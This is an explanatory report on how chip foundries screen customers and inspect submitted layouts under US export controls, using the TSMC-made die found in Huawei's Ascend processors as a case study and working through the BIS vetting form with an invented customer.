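# Foundry customer screening and inspection of submitted chip layouts

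## What a foundry receives and what it is asked to check

A semiconductor foundry fabricates chips that other companies design. US export rules call it a "front-end fabricator", the firm that creates circuits on the surface of a silicon wafer by photolithography, etching and deposition. Many chip designers are "fabless", meaning they own no factory. *SALSy* (2023), a paper on securing chip layouts, points out that outsourcing fabrication lets them avoid the capital expense of a plant. Because design and fabrication are separate, a foundry that can make a powerful processor may know little about what the processor is for or who will end up using it.

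Governments now restrict who may have certain chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export chips above set performance thresholds to China, including chips that foreign factories make with US technology. A buyer who cannot purchase such a chip openly can try to have a foundry make one under another company's name or with a false description of what it does. In 2024, a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC turned up in hardware from Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions.

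Foundries are a good place to catch such orders because few companies can make the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, gives this as a reason for placing reporting duties on foundries. Its foundry due-diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), notes that a small set of fabricators can help verify a much wider set of designers and packaging companies. The rule requires foundries to presume that advanced logic chips are controlled unless shown otherwise.

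Screening an order involves three questions, each requiring different evidence. The first is who the customer is and who is behind it, which the foundry checks through company records, ownership and payments. The second is what the design does, which it checks by examining the circuitry. For export control, this mostly means determining whether the chip is an AI accelerator powerful enough to need a license. The third is whether the design is missing a circuit that some law or agreement requires. One such circuit is a governance block, which is built into a chip to enforce or report on rules about its use, for example by verifying the chip's location or a license.

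What a foundry learns about the customer is largely independent of what it learns about the chip. A well-known, honest designer may order a chip that needs a license, and a shell company may order a harmless microcontroller.

### From description to layout file

A chip takes six forms between the first working description and delivery. Different companies hold different forms, and the later forms contain less readable information.

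| Form | What it contains | Who normally has it | What has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware description | Behavior in readable code, with names, comments and nested modules | Chip designer; vendors of bought-in blocks | Nothing yet |
| Netlist | Logic gates and their connections | Chip designer; sometimes a design-service company | Comments, many names, some module boundaries |
| Layout file (GDS) | Shapes on every layer | Chip designer, design-service company, foundry | Explicit gates and connections; usually the functional hierarchy |
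| Masks | One pattern per layer | Foundry | The single file that held all the layers together |
| Wafer | Many copies of the physical die | Foundry, then packaging house | Any file at all; reading the circuit now takes a microscope |
| Packaged chip | One or more dies, perhaps with memory | Packaging house, then customer | Direct sight of the dies |

Suppose the chip is an AI accelerator, which mainly multiplies numbers and adds up the results. Its engineers start from an architecture specification and write the design at register-transfer level (RTL) in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. The code looks much like software, with a single symbol for multiplication, named signals, and modules inside larger modules. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) notes that analysts can derive control-flow and data-flow graphs from an RTL file. A foundry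 could work out what the chip does much more easily from this code than from the layout, but it normally receives only the layout.

Even the designer may lack readable source for parts of the chip, because designers buy many blocks from outside vendors. According to *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018), "soft" blocks come as RTL code, "firm" blocks go into the netlist, and "hard" blocks come as finished layout that the designer places in the chip. The buyer of a hard block may know it only from the vendor's documentation.

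The next step is logic synthesis, which *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) likens to compiling software. A synthesis tool takes the RTL and a library of the gates available in the chosen manufacturing technology, and produces a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. An eight-bit multiplication, written as one symbol in the RTL, needs 64 AND gates and several dozen one-bit adders in the textbook array design, though the tool may merge some of that logic with adjacent logic. Engineers also add test structures at this stage. They then run formal equivalence checking, a mathematical proof that the netlist behaves as the RTL does. The designer has both files and can run this check, but a foundry without the RTL cannot.

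Software then assigns every gate a position on the die (placement) and draws the wires (routing). The output is the layout file, usually in the GDSII format and often just called the GDS, which describes the circuit's geometry layer by layer. Sending this file to the foundry is called "tape-out".

The information lost by then is mostly what a human reader would want. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2019) lists three things missing for anyone trying to understand a finished circuit: meaningful names or comments, module boundaries, and a hierarchy of modules. All the gates remain, but nothing marks a group of them as a multiplier, let alone as one of many thousands in an accelerator. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware, uses the field's phrase for such a netlist, a "sea of gates". Some names may survive,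 because the GDS format allows named cells and a careless customer may leave revealing names in the file. But a customer with something to hide can remove them without changing the chip.

The company that sends the file may not be the one that conceived the chip. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on hiding circuit designs from foundries, reports that design houses under time pressure outsource steps such as inserting test structures or doing the physical layout to design-service companies, which return a final GDS file. Some design-service companies also place the foundry order. The intermediary is then the foundry's formal customer, and the foundry learns only what the intermediary passes on about the real designer.

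### From masks to a packaged chip

The foundry converts the layout into photolithographic masks, one for each layer, and uses them to print the circuit on wafers. Each wafer carries many copies of the die. *Defense-in-Depth* describes a flow in which the foundry then sends tested wafers to an assembly line, which cuts them into dies and packages the good ones. In *ASSURE* (2020), another paper on hiding designs from foundries, the chips go back to the design house for packaging and testing. Some foundries, including TSMC, package chips themselves.

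How much of the final product a foundry sees depends on who packages it. A package may hold several dies, and its computing power depends on all of them, so the foundry's own records may look normal even when the final product exceeds export-control thresholds. BIS describes a customer who orders a die with a transistor count just below the level that would raise suspicion, then hires a packaging house to build it into a product above those thresholds.

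High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also added at this stage. HBM is stacked memory packaged beside a processor, and most data-center AI chips use it because their arithmetic units would otherwise wait for data. BIS controls HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2, calculated as bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the stack or package in square millimeters. A foundry that ships bare wafers does not see the memory being added. But the processor die needs a matching interface circuit, so the layout contains some evidence that HBM is planned. Someone has to recognize the circuit to notice this.

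### What a foundry already examines

Every layout goes through demanding checks before fabrication. *AI/ML Algorithms and Applications in VLSI Design and Technology* (2022) describes the two main ones, which designers run after placement and routing and before signing off the design. One compares the layout with the physical and electrical design rules of the manufacturing process, such as how wide a wire must be and how far it must be from its neighbor. Foundries commonly repeat this check on the files they receive, since a violation can ruin the yield. Because the check tests geometry, it applies the same rules to a wire whether it is part of a video decoder or a matrix multiplier.

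The other check compares the layout with the source schematic to confirm that the shapes form the intended circuit. This comes closer to checking function, because software has to work out from the shapes which transistors exist and how they connect. But the customer supplies the schematic, so a match shows only that two of the customer's files agree, and a mislabeled accelerator would still match its own schematic.

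Mask preparation also doesn't require knowing what a chip is for. Patterns near the limit of what light can print come out distorted, so engineers use computational lithography, which is computer modeling that predicts the distortion and corrects for it. The software works on shapes and their surroundings and doesn't need information about what the circuit computes. Production testing does operate the circuit, but its purpose is to find manufacturing defects. For much of the logic, the tester can load values into the chip's storage elements through the added test structures, read the results and compare them with a list of expected answers. A chip can therefore pass without anyone in the test house knowing what it is for.

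So the foundry has the complete circuit but no routine reason to work out what it does. Fyrbiak and colleagues observe that a foundry can obtain the netlist directly from the layout, whereas an outsider has to strip a finished chip layer by layer and photograph it. Identifying recognizable functions in that netlist is a separate research problem. According to BIS, contracts may also forbid a foundry to analyze confidential business information such as a design file, and performance can be hard to assess even with the file.

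A foundry knows for certain how it makes a chip. The process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 7 nm or 28 nm, and sets how densely transistors fit. BIS calls the node "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and treats the transistor count as verifiable once the foundry and packaging house share information. The due-diligence rule therefore starts from the node. It applies to logic chips at the 16/14 nm node or below, and to any that use non-planar transistors, in which the channel stands up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Many phone and laptop processors meet that description, so the node alone cannot show that a chip is controlled, and the rule provides ways to show that a particular chip is not. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a further rule, in force since 19 November 2026,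 restricts those options for some designers.

### The measure of computing power

The legal question about function is at least precise. US rules place the most powerful chips in category 3A090.a, and the main test is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and the factor of 2 is there because datasheets conventionally count this as two operations. The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. TPP is summed over all processing units on the chip. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP is used. The figure must exclude the speed-up that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

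An accelerator with 200,000 eight-bit units, each completing one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle at 1.5 gigahertz, performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulates a second. Its TPP is 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that performs half as many per second on sixteen-bit numbers has the same TPP.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. In the January 2025 text of the BIS rule, a chip falls under 3A090.a if it has

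- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The density test catches smaller chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. A TPP of 3,000 on 400 square millimeters gives a density of 7.5, which is inside the category. The same TPP on 600 square millimeters gives a density of 5.0, so the chip falls in the lower category, 3A090.b.

The area is the only one of these quantities that the foundry can measure directly. The layout also contains the number of arithmetic units and their bit length, but the foundry has to be able to identify the units. The layout does not specify the clock speed, although the circuit's timing sets an upper limit on it. For the peak rate, BIS uses the highest value that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, which the foundry cannot rely on if the customer is lying. Both categories exempt chips with a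 TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, a condition that the foundry cannot check from any design file.

### Screening and trusted foundries

Governments have long worried about chip factories, mostly about whether customers can trust them. Trusted-foundry programs vet the foundry on behalf of a customer, typically a defense agency, whereas screening checks whether the foundry can trust the customer.

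Much of the academic literature reflects the older worry. *SALSy* treats the foundry as untrusted because the designer neither owns nor oversees it, and lists what a hostile one might do: steal the design, make extra copies to sell, or insert a hidden circuit (a "hardware Trojan") that leaks data or gives an attacker remote control. *ASSURE* assumes a rogue employee who reads the design files to work out what the chip does. A foundry would need the same skill to screen designs, so research on this attack is also evidence of what an inspecting foundry could achieve.

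Techniques that protect a design from an untrusted foundry also make it harder for the foundry to check what it is making. In logic locking, the designer adds gates that depend on a key and keeps the key from the foundry. In split manufacturing, different foundries make different parts of the chip, so none of them has the whole circuit. Honest companies have good reason to use both, so a foundry that receives a locked design cannot tell from the file alone whether the customer fears theft or wants to hide an accelerator.

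## The TSMC-made die found in Huawei's AI processor

According to government officials, TSMC made more than two million AI accelerator dies that ended up with Huawei, while US rules barred it from making anything for Huawei without a license. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, reportedly ordered them. The dies came to light in October 2024, after a Canadian firm bought a Huawei product and took its processor apart.

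### From the 2020 cut-off to the teardown

Huawei used to order chips from TSMC openly, including the Ascend 910, an accelerator for training AI models. Huawei presented it to engineers in 2019, and AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* records that the talk covered the manufacturing process and number of cores and included a die photograph. The United States restricted Huawei that year and tightened the restrictions in 2020 to cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology. TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei after 15 September 2020.

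A successor, the Ascend 910B, appeared anyway. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* traces it to server products from as early as 2022 and reports that the Chinese internet company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units in 2023. Observers generally assumed that SMIC, China's largest foundry, made the processor. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, treated the 910B as a chip Huawei had designed for SMIC to make.

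The Canadian firm TechInsights tested that assumption by buying an Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and grinding down its processor to examine the silicon, according to heise online's *Surprise*. It identified TSMC as the manufacturer, whereas a year earlier it had examined a Huawei phone processor and identified SMIC.

What happened next is disputed. According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC about the die before publishing, which prompted TSMC to notify the US Commerce Department. A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC discovered on 11 October that one customer's chips had reached Huawei, halted shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese governments (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024).

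The other account credits TSMC's own checks. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly uncovers Huawei's plot to circumvent US export controls*, drawing on the Financial Times, says a customer ordered a chip resembling the 910B, and TSMC canceled the order after becoming alarmed by the chip's similarity to the older Ascend 910. This account must be incomplete, because a finished TSMC die was already inside a Huawei product by then. The two accounts may describe different stages, in which TechInsights tipped off TSMC and TSMC then searched its orders and found the matching design. If so, the comparison identified the customer only after delivery.

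US officials may have had their own suspicions. Bloomberg reports that BIS met TSMC in mid-October to discuss, among other things, whether third-party distributors gave China access to restricted technology. The meeting did not cover the teardown.

### Sophgo and the denials

Within days, Reuters named the customer as Sophgo, which is affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. Two sources said Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in the 910B, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). Taiwan's economic ministry would not name the customer, but told AFP it was "an old client" whose relationship with TSMC predated the 2020 deadline.

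Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to that effect. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions took effect and had "never launched the 910B chip". Heise online notes that there is no official documentation for the chip or the card, though Huawei has reportedly sold such systems to large Chinese cloud companies since 2022. Neither Huawei's statement about production through TSMC nor TSMC's statement that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 rules out that another company placed the order.

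According to the Taiwanese official, TSMC was still shipping to the customer in October 2024, so that customer's chips were not old stock. Old stock had at first been a possible innocent explanation for the die, because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the cut-off and was still putting them in laptops in late 2023.

The US government acted on the case without publishing its findings. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. On 15 January 2025 BIS issued the foundry due-diligence rule and added Sophgo and 15 other organizations to the Entity List, the US list of organizations to which exports need a license. BIS's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025), accuses the newly listed companies of acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's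 chip production, but does not mention Huawei or the die.

Teardowns establish that TSMC made the die and that Huawei used it. The evidence that it came through Sophgo is much weaker. Anonymous sources said the die matched Sophgo's order, which is consistent with TSMC halting shipments to Sophgo and with Sophgo's addition to the Entity List. It is not publicly known how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, or who at either company knew about it.

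A second teardown showed that the dies were still in use. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had analyzed the Ascend 910C, a newer processor that holds two dies of the 910B type. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that in October TechInsights said TSMC had made the dies in multiple samples. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024 and that production had stopped since then. Old stock is enough to explain the finding, so the 910C is not evidence that TSMC was still making the die.

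### How many dies

Published estimates of the number of dies run from 2 million to 3 million. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* calculates that this would be enough for a million 910C processors. CSIS's industry sources said that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave roughly 750,000.

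Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, put the number of dies at nearly 3 million in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 2.9 million, bought through Sophgo as about $500 million of 7 nm wafers. It divides these dies between 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs. Neither total comes from a published shipping record, and the two may not be independent.

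SMIC also made the die, but nobody outside China seems to know how many it made. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* says the number is unknown. Patel and his co-authors believe that TSMC made the vast majority, and say every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired contained TSMC silicon, though those samples may not represent the whole supply.

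Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies mattered because SMIC was slow to increase production. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, call it a "die bank" that supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025 they expected it to run out within nine months. They also believe Huawei was still getting other chips from TSMC through shell companies, including network switches and a data-center processor on the more advanced 5 nm node. No teardown like those of the Ascend chips supports that claim.

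### The die and its predecessor

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compares photographs of both generations published by a chip enthusiast, Kurnalsalts, and gives the dimensions. The article assumes that SMIC made the 910B die, as was commonly believed before the teardown, but this doesn't affect the measurements. A TechInsights profile gives performance figures for the older chip, and xpu.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void* estimates a gain of about 25 percent for the newer one.

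| | Ascend 910 compute die | Ascend 910B compute die |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | N7+, a 7 nm process that prints some layers with extreme ultraviolet light | 7 nm; exact version not public |
| Dimensions | 14.6 × 31.25 mm | 21.32 × 31.22 mm |
| Area | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| AI cores visible | 32 | 25, apparently of a new design |
| Peak 16-bit performance | 256 trillion operations per second | About 320 trillion (estimate) |
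| TPP calculated from that | About 4,100 | About 5,100 |

By these figures, the 910B die exceeds the TPP threshold of 4,800 for the most tightly controlled chips. The margin is thin and the 25 percent is a guess, but the density test gives the same result. Even if the new die were no faster than the old one, its performance density would be about 6.2, above the limit of 5.92.

Those thresholds date from October 2023. According to CSIS, the 2022 version of the rule combined processing power with the speed of a chip's connections to other chips. TSMC's need for a license to make a batch for Sophgo, a Chinese company, could therefore depend on when it made the batch, and Reuters says only that production took place in "recent years". The date makes no difference for Huawei, because TSMC needed a license for any chip it supplied to the company after September 2020.

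The transistor count is less certain than the area. A commonly repeated figure for the whole 910C is 53 billion, or about 27 billion per die. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made on a 7 nm process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters. At that density, the 910B die would have about 44 billion.

### Whether TSMC paid a penalty

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and that there had been no public action against the company. Several publications state that the US government fined TSMC $1 billion, but their figure comes from this report. Export regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, and SemiAnalysis puts the value of the wafers at $500 million, which would make the maximum $1 billion. Action against a company usually begins with a "proposed charging letter", which sets out the alleged violations and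 gives the company 30 days to respond.

Later accounts presented the possible fine as fact. A week after the Reuters report, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that TSMC "is being fined". IFP, a Washington think tank, described a $1 billion fine as "being assessed", and by October 2025 Notebookcheck was reporting that TSMC had already been fined.

BIS's announcements make it very unlikely that TSMC was fined $1 billion. In February 2026 BIS (2026) settled with the equipment maker Applied Materials for about $252 million and called it the second-highest penalty in its history. The highest would be the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023, also over sales to Huawei. A $1 billion fine on TSMC would have put Applied Materials third. There is no public record of a TSMC penalty since then either, although BIS has continued to bring Huawei cases, including a $36 million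 settlement with Bosch, announced in June 2026, over about $72 million of foreign-made parts.

If TSMC settles, the amount may be well below the maximum. Seagate paid roughly a quarter of the value of its shipments and Bosch about half. The same proportions of $500 million would be about $135 million to $250 million.

### What a check before fabrication could have caught

An ownership check would probably have found no link between Sophgo and Huawei. Reporting on the case ties Sophgo to Bitmain. Sophgo was an established designer that TSMC had known for years, so CSIS's phrase "shell companies" fits it poorly, and checks run only on new customers would have missed it too. SemiAnalysis blames TSMC's "weak end customer checks" and says that Huawei also obtained wafers through many other established Chinese design firms.

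TSMC could have asked where the dies went next. They had to be packaged with memory before they could work as accelerators, and identifying the packaging company might have led TSMC to Huawei. TSMC now looks more closely at customers' packaging providers and shipping routes, as well as their parent companies and major shareholders, under guidance described in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

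The size of the order was a better clue. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for at most 106 dies of 666 square millimeters, so 2 million dies need at least 19,000 wafers and 2.9 million need at least 27,000, before any losses to defects or to the wafer's round edge. Nvidia reportedly shipped about 1 million of its H20 chips to China in 2024. Sophgo would have needed buyers on a similar scale for a processor that few people had heard of. Still, BIS describes Sophgo as an AI company, so an order for accelerators was not unusual in itself. Its link to Bitmain may also have made large volumes look normal, because mining companies buy chips in bulk. If the orders arrived in installments over two or three years, the total would have been clear only to someone who added them up.

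TSMC could have questioned the order based on the die's design alone, without suspecting Huawei. Heim argues that TSMC should not have made such a chip for any company headquartered in China, given the design's purpose and the risk of diversion. TSMC's own records showed that the die was made at 7 nm and measured 666 square millimeters, far larger than a phone processor. Circuits for connecting to high-bandwidth memory would have narrowed the possible uses further. Together, these features would have justified stopping the order until Sophgo explained it, though they could not have shown who was behind it.

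The January 2025 rule sets a threshold of 30 billion transistors. The two estimates for this die fall on either side of it, so a count supplied by the customer would have been harder for TSMC to use. But the rule is based on how many transistors could fit on the die, calculated by multiplying its area by the density the process allows. At roughly 90 million transistors per square millimeter for TSMC's 7 nm process, that gives about 60 billion.

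A contributor to *TSMC Says It Has Alerted US of Potential China Ai Chip Curbs*, a discussion on the SemiWiki engineering forum, recalls that in 2022 TSMC stopped production for Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, based on public information about its processor's performance. Biren had advertised that performance, but the 910B had no official launch or datasheet, so TSMC would have had to work out the 910B's performance from the design.

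### Comparing a new layout with old ones

TSMC had evidence that few others could use, because it had manufactured the Ascend 910 and so had received its layout. A foundry could keep the layouts of every customer that later comes under sanctions and compare each new submission with them. Heise online argues that TSMC must have known what it was making, unless the 910B was such an extensive redesign that nobody could connect it with the 910.

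The simplest version of this comparison looks for copied shapes. A layout file consists largely of cells, small pieces of drawing that the file places many times. Software could compute a fingerprint of each cell and look for the same fingerprints in the sanctioned company's files. It would first have to discard the cells that the foundry supplies to all its customers and the blocks that outside vendors sell to many of them, leaving only the designer's own work. Otherwise, every legitimate design would match too. In an accelerator, one matching core could account for much of the die, because the same core appears dozens of times.

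Judging from the photographs, a direct comparison of the two layouts might well have failed. The 910B die is 46 percent larger than its predecessor and has fewer cores, apparently of a new type. If Huawei also moved from N7+ to another version of the 7 nm process, it would have had to redraw even the circuits it kept, because the two versions have different design rules. Redrawing would not affect a comparison of netlists, which record how gates connect rather than their shapes, but that comparison takes far more work and could still fail to match a redesigned core. Smaller blocks that Huawei had no reason to change, such as the network linking the cores, might have matched. Both layouts are confidential, so outsiders cannot test this.

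A match would also need interpretation, because two companies may share a circuit if one licensed it to the other or if an engineer took it to a new job. The method works only against a company whose earlier designs the foundry holds, so it could have exposed Huawei at TSMC but not a designer that had always used another foundry. TSMC already had the Huawei designs it needed for the comparison, though its contracts may not have allowed it to use them this way.

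## Checking who the customer is

Before a foundry examines a layout, it has to decide whether to accept the company that sent it as a customer. Banks call this check "know your customer" (KYC), and BIS uses the same name for its version for foundries.

The foundry first identifies the legal entity that will sign the contract by its exact registered name, number and country. A brand name is not enough, because several companies in different countries may trade under it. The foundry then traces ownership. A shareholder may itself be a company with shareholders, so the foundry works upward to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain, and to the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business.

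The foundry then screens those names against government lists. US exporters use the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other lists of restricted parties. The foundry also considers whether the order fits the customer's size and business. Lastly, it identifies both the packaging house that will receive the wafers and the consignee, the party that will finally receive the goods.

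The customer supplies most of the information about its identity and owners, and the foundry can check it only against whatever public registries contain. Quantities, payments and delivery addresses are harder to falsify because they appear in the foundry's own records.

### The vetting form

The January 2025 foundry due-diligence rule includes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions, which BIS publishes as Supplement No. 2 to Part 743 of the export regulations. Foundries must complete the form for "authorized" chip designers when the chip falls under category 3A090.a or the rule presumes that it does. This status covers companies in Taiwan and certain other countries before the US government has individually approved them. Designers had until April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved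 the deadline to 31 December 2026.

Every question is worded so that "yes" is the worrying answer. Several refer to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

| Group | Subjects of the questions | What a "yes" may reveal | A common innocent reason for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (7 questions) | Missing website; website hosted in another region; foreign phone code; email without the company's domain; invalid address; civilian company at a military site; corporate records that contradict the company's claims | A company that exists only on paper or is not in the business it describes | A cloud provider hosts the website abroad |
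| List screening (3) | Name, address, and senior managers or technical leaders, each against the Consolidated Screening List | A restricted company ordering under its own name, from its own premises or through its own staff | Two companies have similar names or share an office building |
| Ownership and other parties (3) | Parents, subsidiaries and beneficial owners in Macau or a D:5 country, or on the list; other parties to the deal in those places | Control from a restricted country, or a restricted destination | A European designer has a sales subsidiary in Shanghai |
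| General red flags (8) | Implausible end use; excessive quantity; freight forwarder as final destination; several forwarders in third countries; refusal to discuss end users; documents naming other companies; overpayment; money from unrelated third countries | An order that makes more sense if someone else is the real buyer | An overseas investor pays a start-up's deposit |

The foundry can still accept an order after a "yes" if it resolves the concern. Each answer has a space beside it for explaining the resolution, and only an unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag. If there is a red flag, the foundry has to investigate further before it proceeds. If it still cannot settle the matter, BIS expects it to request an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

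The same procedure applies to both minor and serious answers. A missing website may mean nothing, but a confirmed match with the Entity List triggers its own license requirement. The form has no scoring system, and the rule does not define a satisfactory explanation, so two foundries could reach different decisions on the same facts. BIS calls the questions best practices and warns that they do not cover everything a foundry should check.

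The foundry sends the form to BIS with a quarterly report that also names the chip's designer, the products and the quantity sold. The report covers chips that have already shipped and is due up to 30 days after the quarter ends. If the quarter ends on 31 January, a foundry that ships a die on 1 November may report it as late as 2 March. BIS can compare reports from several foundries and notice patterns, but the foundry decides whether to ship.

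### An invented customer

Suppose a Dutch chip designer called Halden Vision wants 200,000 dies on a 7 nm process. The company is two years old and says its processor will go into traffic cameras.

Five of the seven legitimacy questions get a "no". Halden has a website, a Dutch phone number, its own email domain and a real office with no military neighbor. One question gets a "yes" because the website's internet address is in the United States, but the foundry confirms that the address belongs to an ordinary cloud provider. The other "yes" is harder to resolve, because Halden's sales presentation mentions 120 engineers while its official filings show 14 employees. Halden explains that the other engineers work for a design-service company in Taiwan, and provides the contract. That accounts for the difference, but it raises the question, which is not on the form, of whether Halden designed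 the chip at all.

List screening produced three "no" answers. But to check for an overlap in technical leadership, the foundry had to ask Halden for names, and Halden chose which ones to provide.

The ownership questions are harder. A Dutch holding company owns Halden, and a fund in the British Virgin Islands owns 70 percent of the holding company. Halden says it does not know who the fund's investors are. The true answer to both questions about Halden's owners is "unknown", but the form has no box for that, so a careful foundry would enter "yes". The other parties are a packaging house in Taiwan and a distributor in Singapore, neither in a D:5 country.

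Two of the eight general questions get a "yes". The quantity is large for a company of 14 people with no previous product, although Halden can show a purchase order from the distributor. The deposit came from a Hong Kong company that appears nowhere else in the paperwork. Halden describes it as an affiliate of the fund.

The foundry now has 15 "no" answers and six "yes" answers. It has explained the website and the staff numbers, and the purchase order partly explains the quantity. The other three "yes" answers depend on who is behind the fund, so the foundry should ask the fund for a certified list of its investors. If they are European pension funds, the order can probably go ahead. If a Chinese company controls the fund, Halden never qualified as an authorized designer. If the fund refuses to answer, the foundry should go to BIS before shipping anything.

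A better-prepared buyer could avoid most of this. It could replace the fund with a nominee, a local person who holds the shares on someone else's behalf, and pay the deposit through a Dutch bank. Halden would then have three "yes" answers, each with a document to explain it. The form is good at catching careless front companies, and it gives honest foundry employees a reason to ask awkward questions. It helps them much less against a buyer who has read it, which any buyer can do because BIS publishes it.

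### How a buyer stays out of sight

A shell company has a legal identity but no real business of its own. Most shell companies are lawful, and many hold shares in other companies. BIS reports "persistent efforts" to evade its chip controls through shell companies and other intermediaries.

A shell company would struggle to order advanced chips directly, because designing for a 7 nm process takes skilled engineers and tens of millions of dollars, and a foundry would notice if its customer had neither. A shell is more useful as a shareholder, source of payment or consignee, because the foundry has less reason to expect companies in those roles to have engineers.

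A foundry can trace the person behind a shell company only if someone has recorded who that person is. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman consider three possible sources of that information: police investigations, government company registries, and the firms that sell shell companies. Police powers mostly stop at national borders. At the time, the three researchers knew of only one registry, in Jersey, that held the identities of beneficial owners. The sellers could collect identity documents, but many did not. One seller told the researchers, "no information is taken, so none can be given." Britain, the European Union and the United States have since passed laws to register beneficial owners, but a registry helps a foundry only if the foundry has access to it and the entries are true.

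Overseas subsidiaries present a different difficulty. A Chinese company can openly set up a design subsidiary in another country, and the foundry can identify the parent in a few minutes. Whether the foundry can accept the subsidiary's order then depends on whether the law applies the parent's restrictions to it. In June 2026, US senators from both parties urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for such subsidiaries, according to TechNews' *美跨黨派議員促川普政府，阻中國海外子公司向台積電下單 AI 晶片* (2026). A week earlier, the administration had acted on a similar gap in the export rules for finished chips from companies such as Nvidia.

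BIS's November 2026 rule makes the parent's location more important. Morrison Foerster explains that some ways to show that a chip is not controlled now depend on where the designer is and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A foundry that gets the parent wrong may therefore apply the wrong legal test to the chip. Headquarters are an imperfect guide to control. A Chinese investor with 40 percent of the shares, a board seat and a contract to buy all of the company's output may direct the company without being its parent.

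A design-service company can hide the real designer without any false ownership records. If it places the order, the foundry may vet a respectable company with known owners and no connection to any restricted party, and that company may answer every question correctly. The 21 questions don't cover whether the customer designed the chip itself. The quarterly report must include the designer's name, but the foundry will usually get it from the intermediary. To check it, the foundry could ask for the contract between the two companies, speak to the design team and vet the designer as it would a customer. The intermediary may resist, because once the foundry knows the intermediary's clients, it could deal with them directly.

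A customer's ownership can also change after the foundry has checked it, since advanced wafers spend around three months in production. Designers on the US government's approved list must request a change to their listing if control of the company changes, and must promptly report any other material change. They also have to accept site visits by US officials, but the system relies mainly on designers to report changes themselves. A foundry could protect itself by checking ownership again before it makes the masks and before it ships, and by requiring customers in its contracts to report new owners. Even so, a long-standing customer may cause trouble without any change of ownership, as the Sophgo case showed.

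### The rule on affiliates of listed companies

Checking a customer's name against the Entity List can miss a company that a listed organization owns. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its affiliates rule, often called the "50 percent rule". Under the rule, Entity List restrictions automatically cover any company that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities (BIS, Federal Register, 2025).

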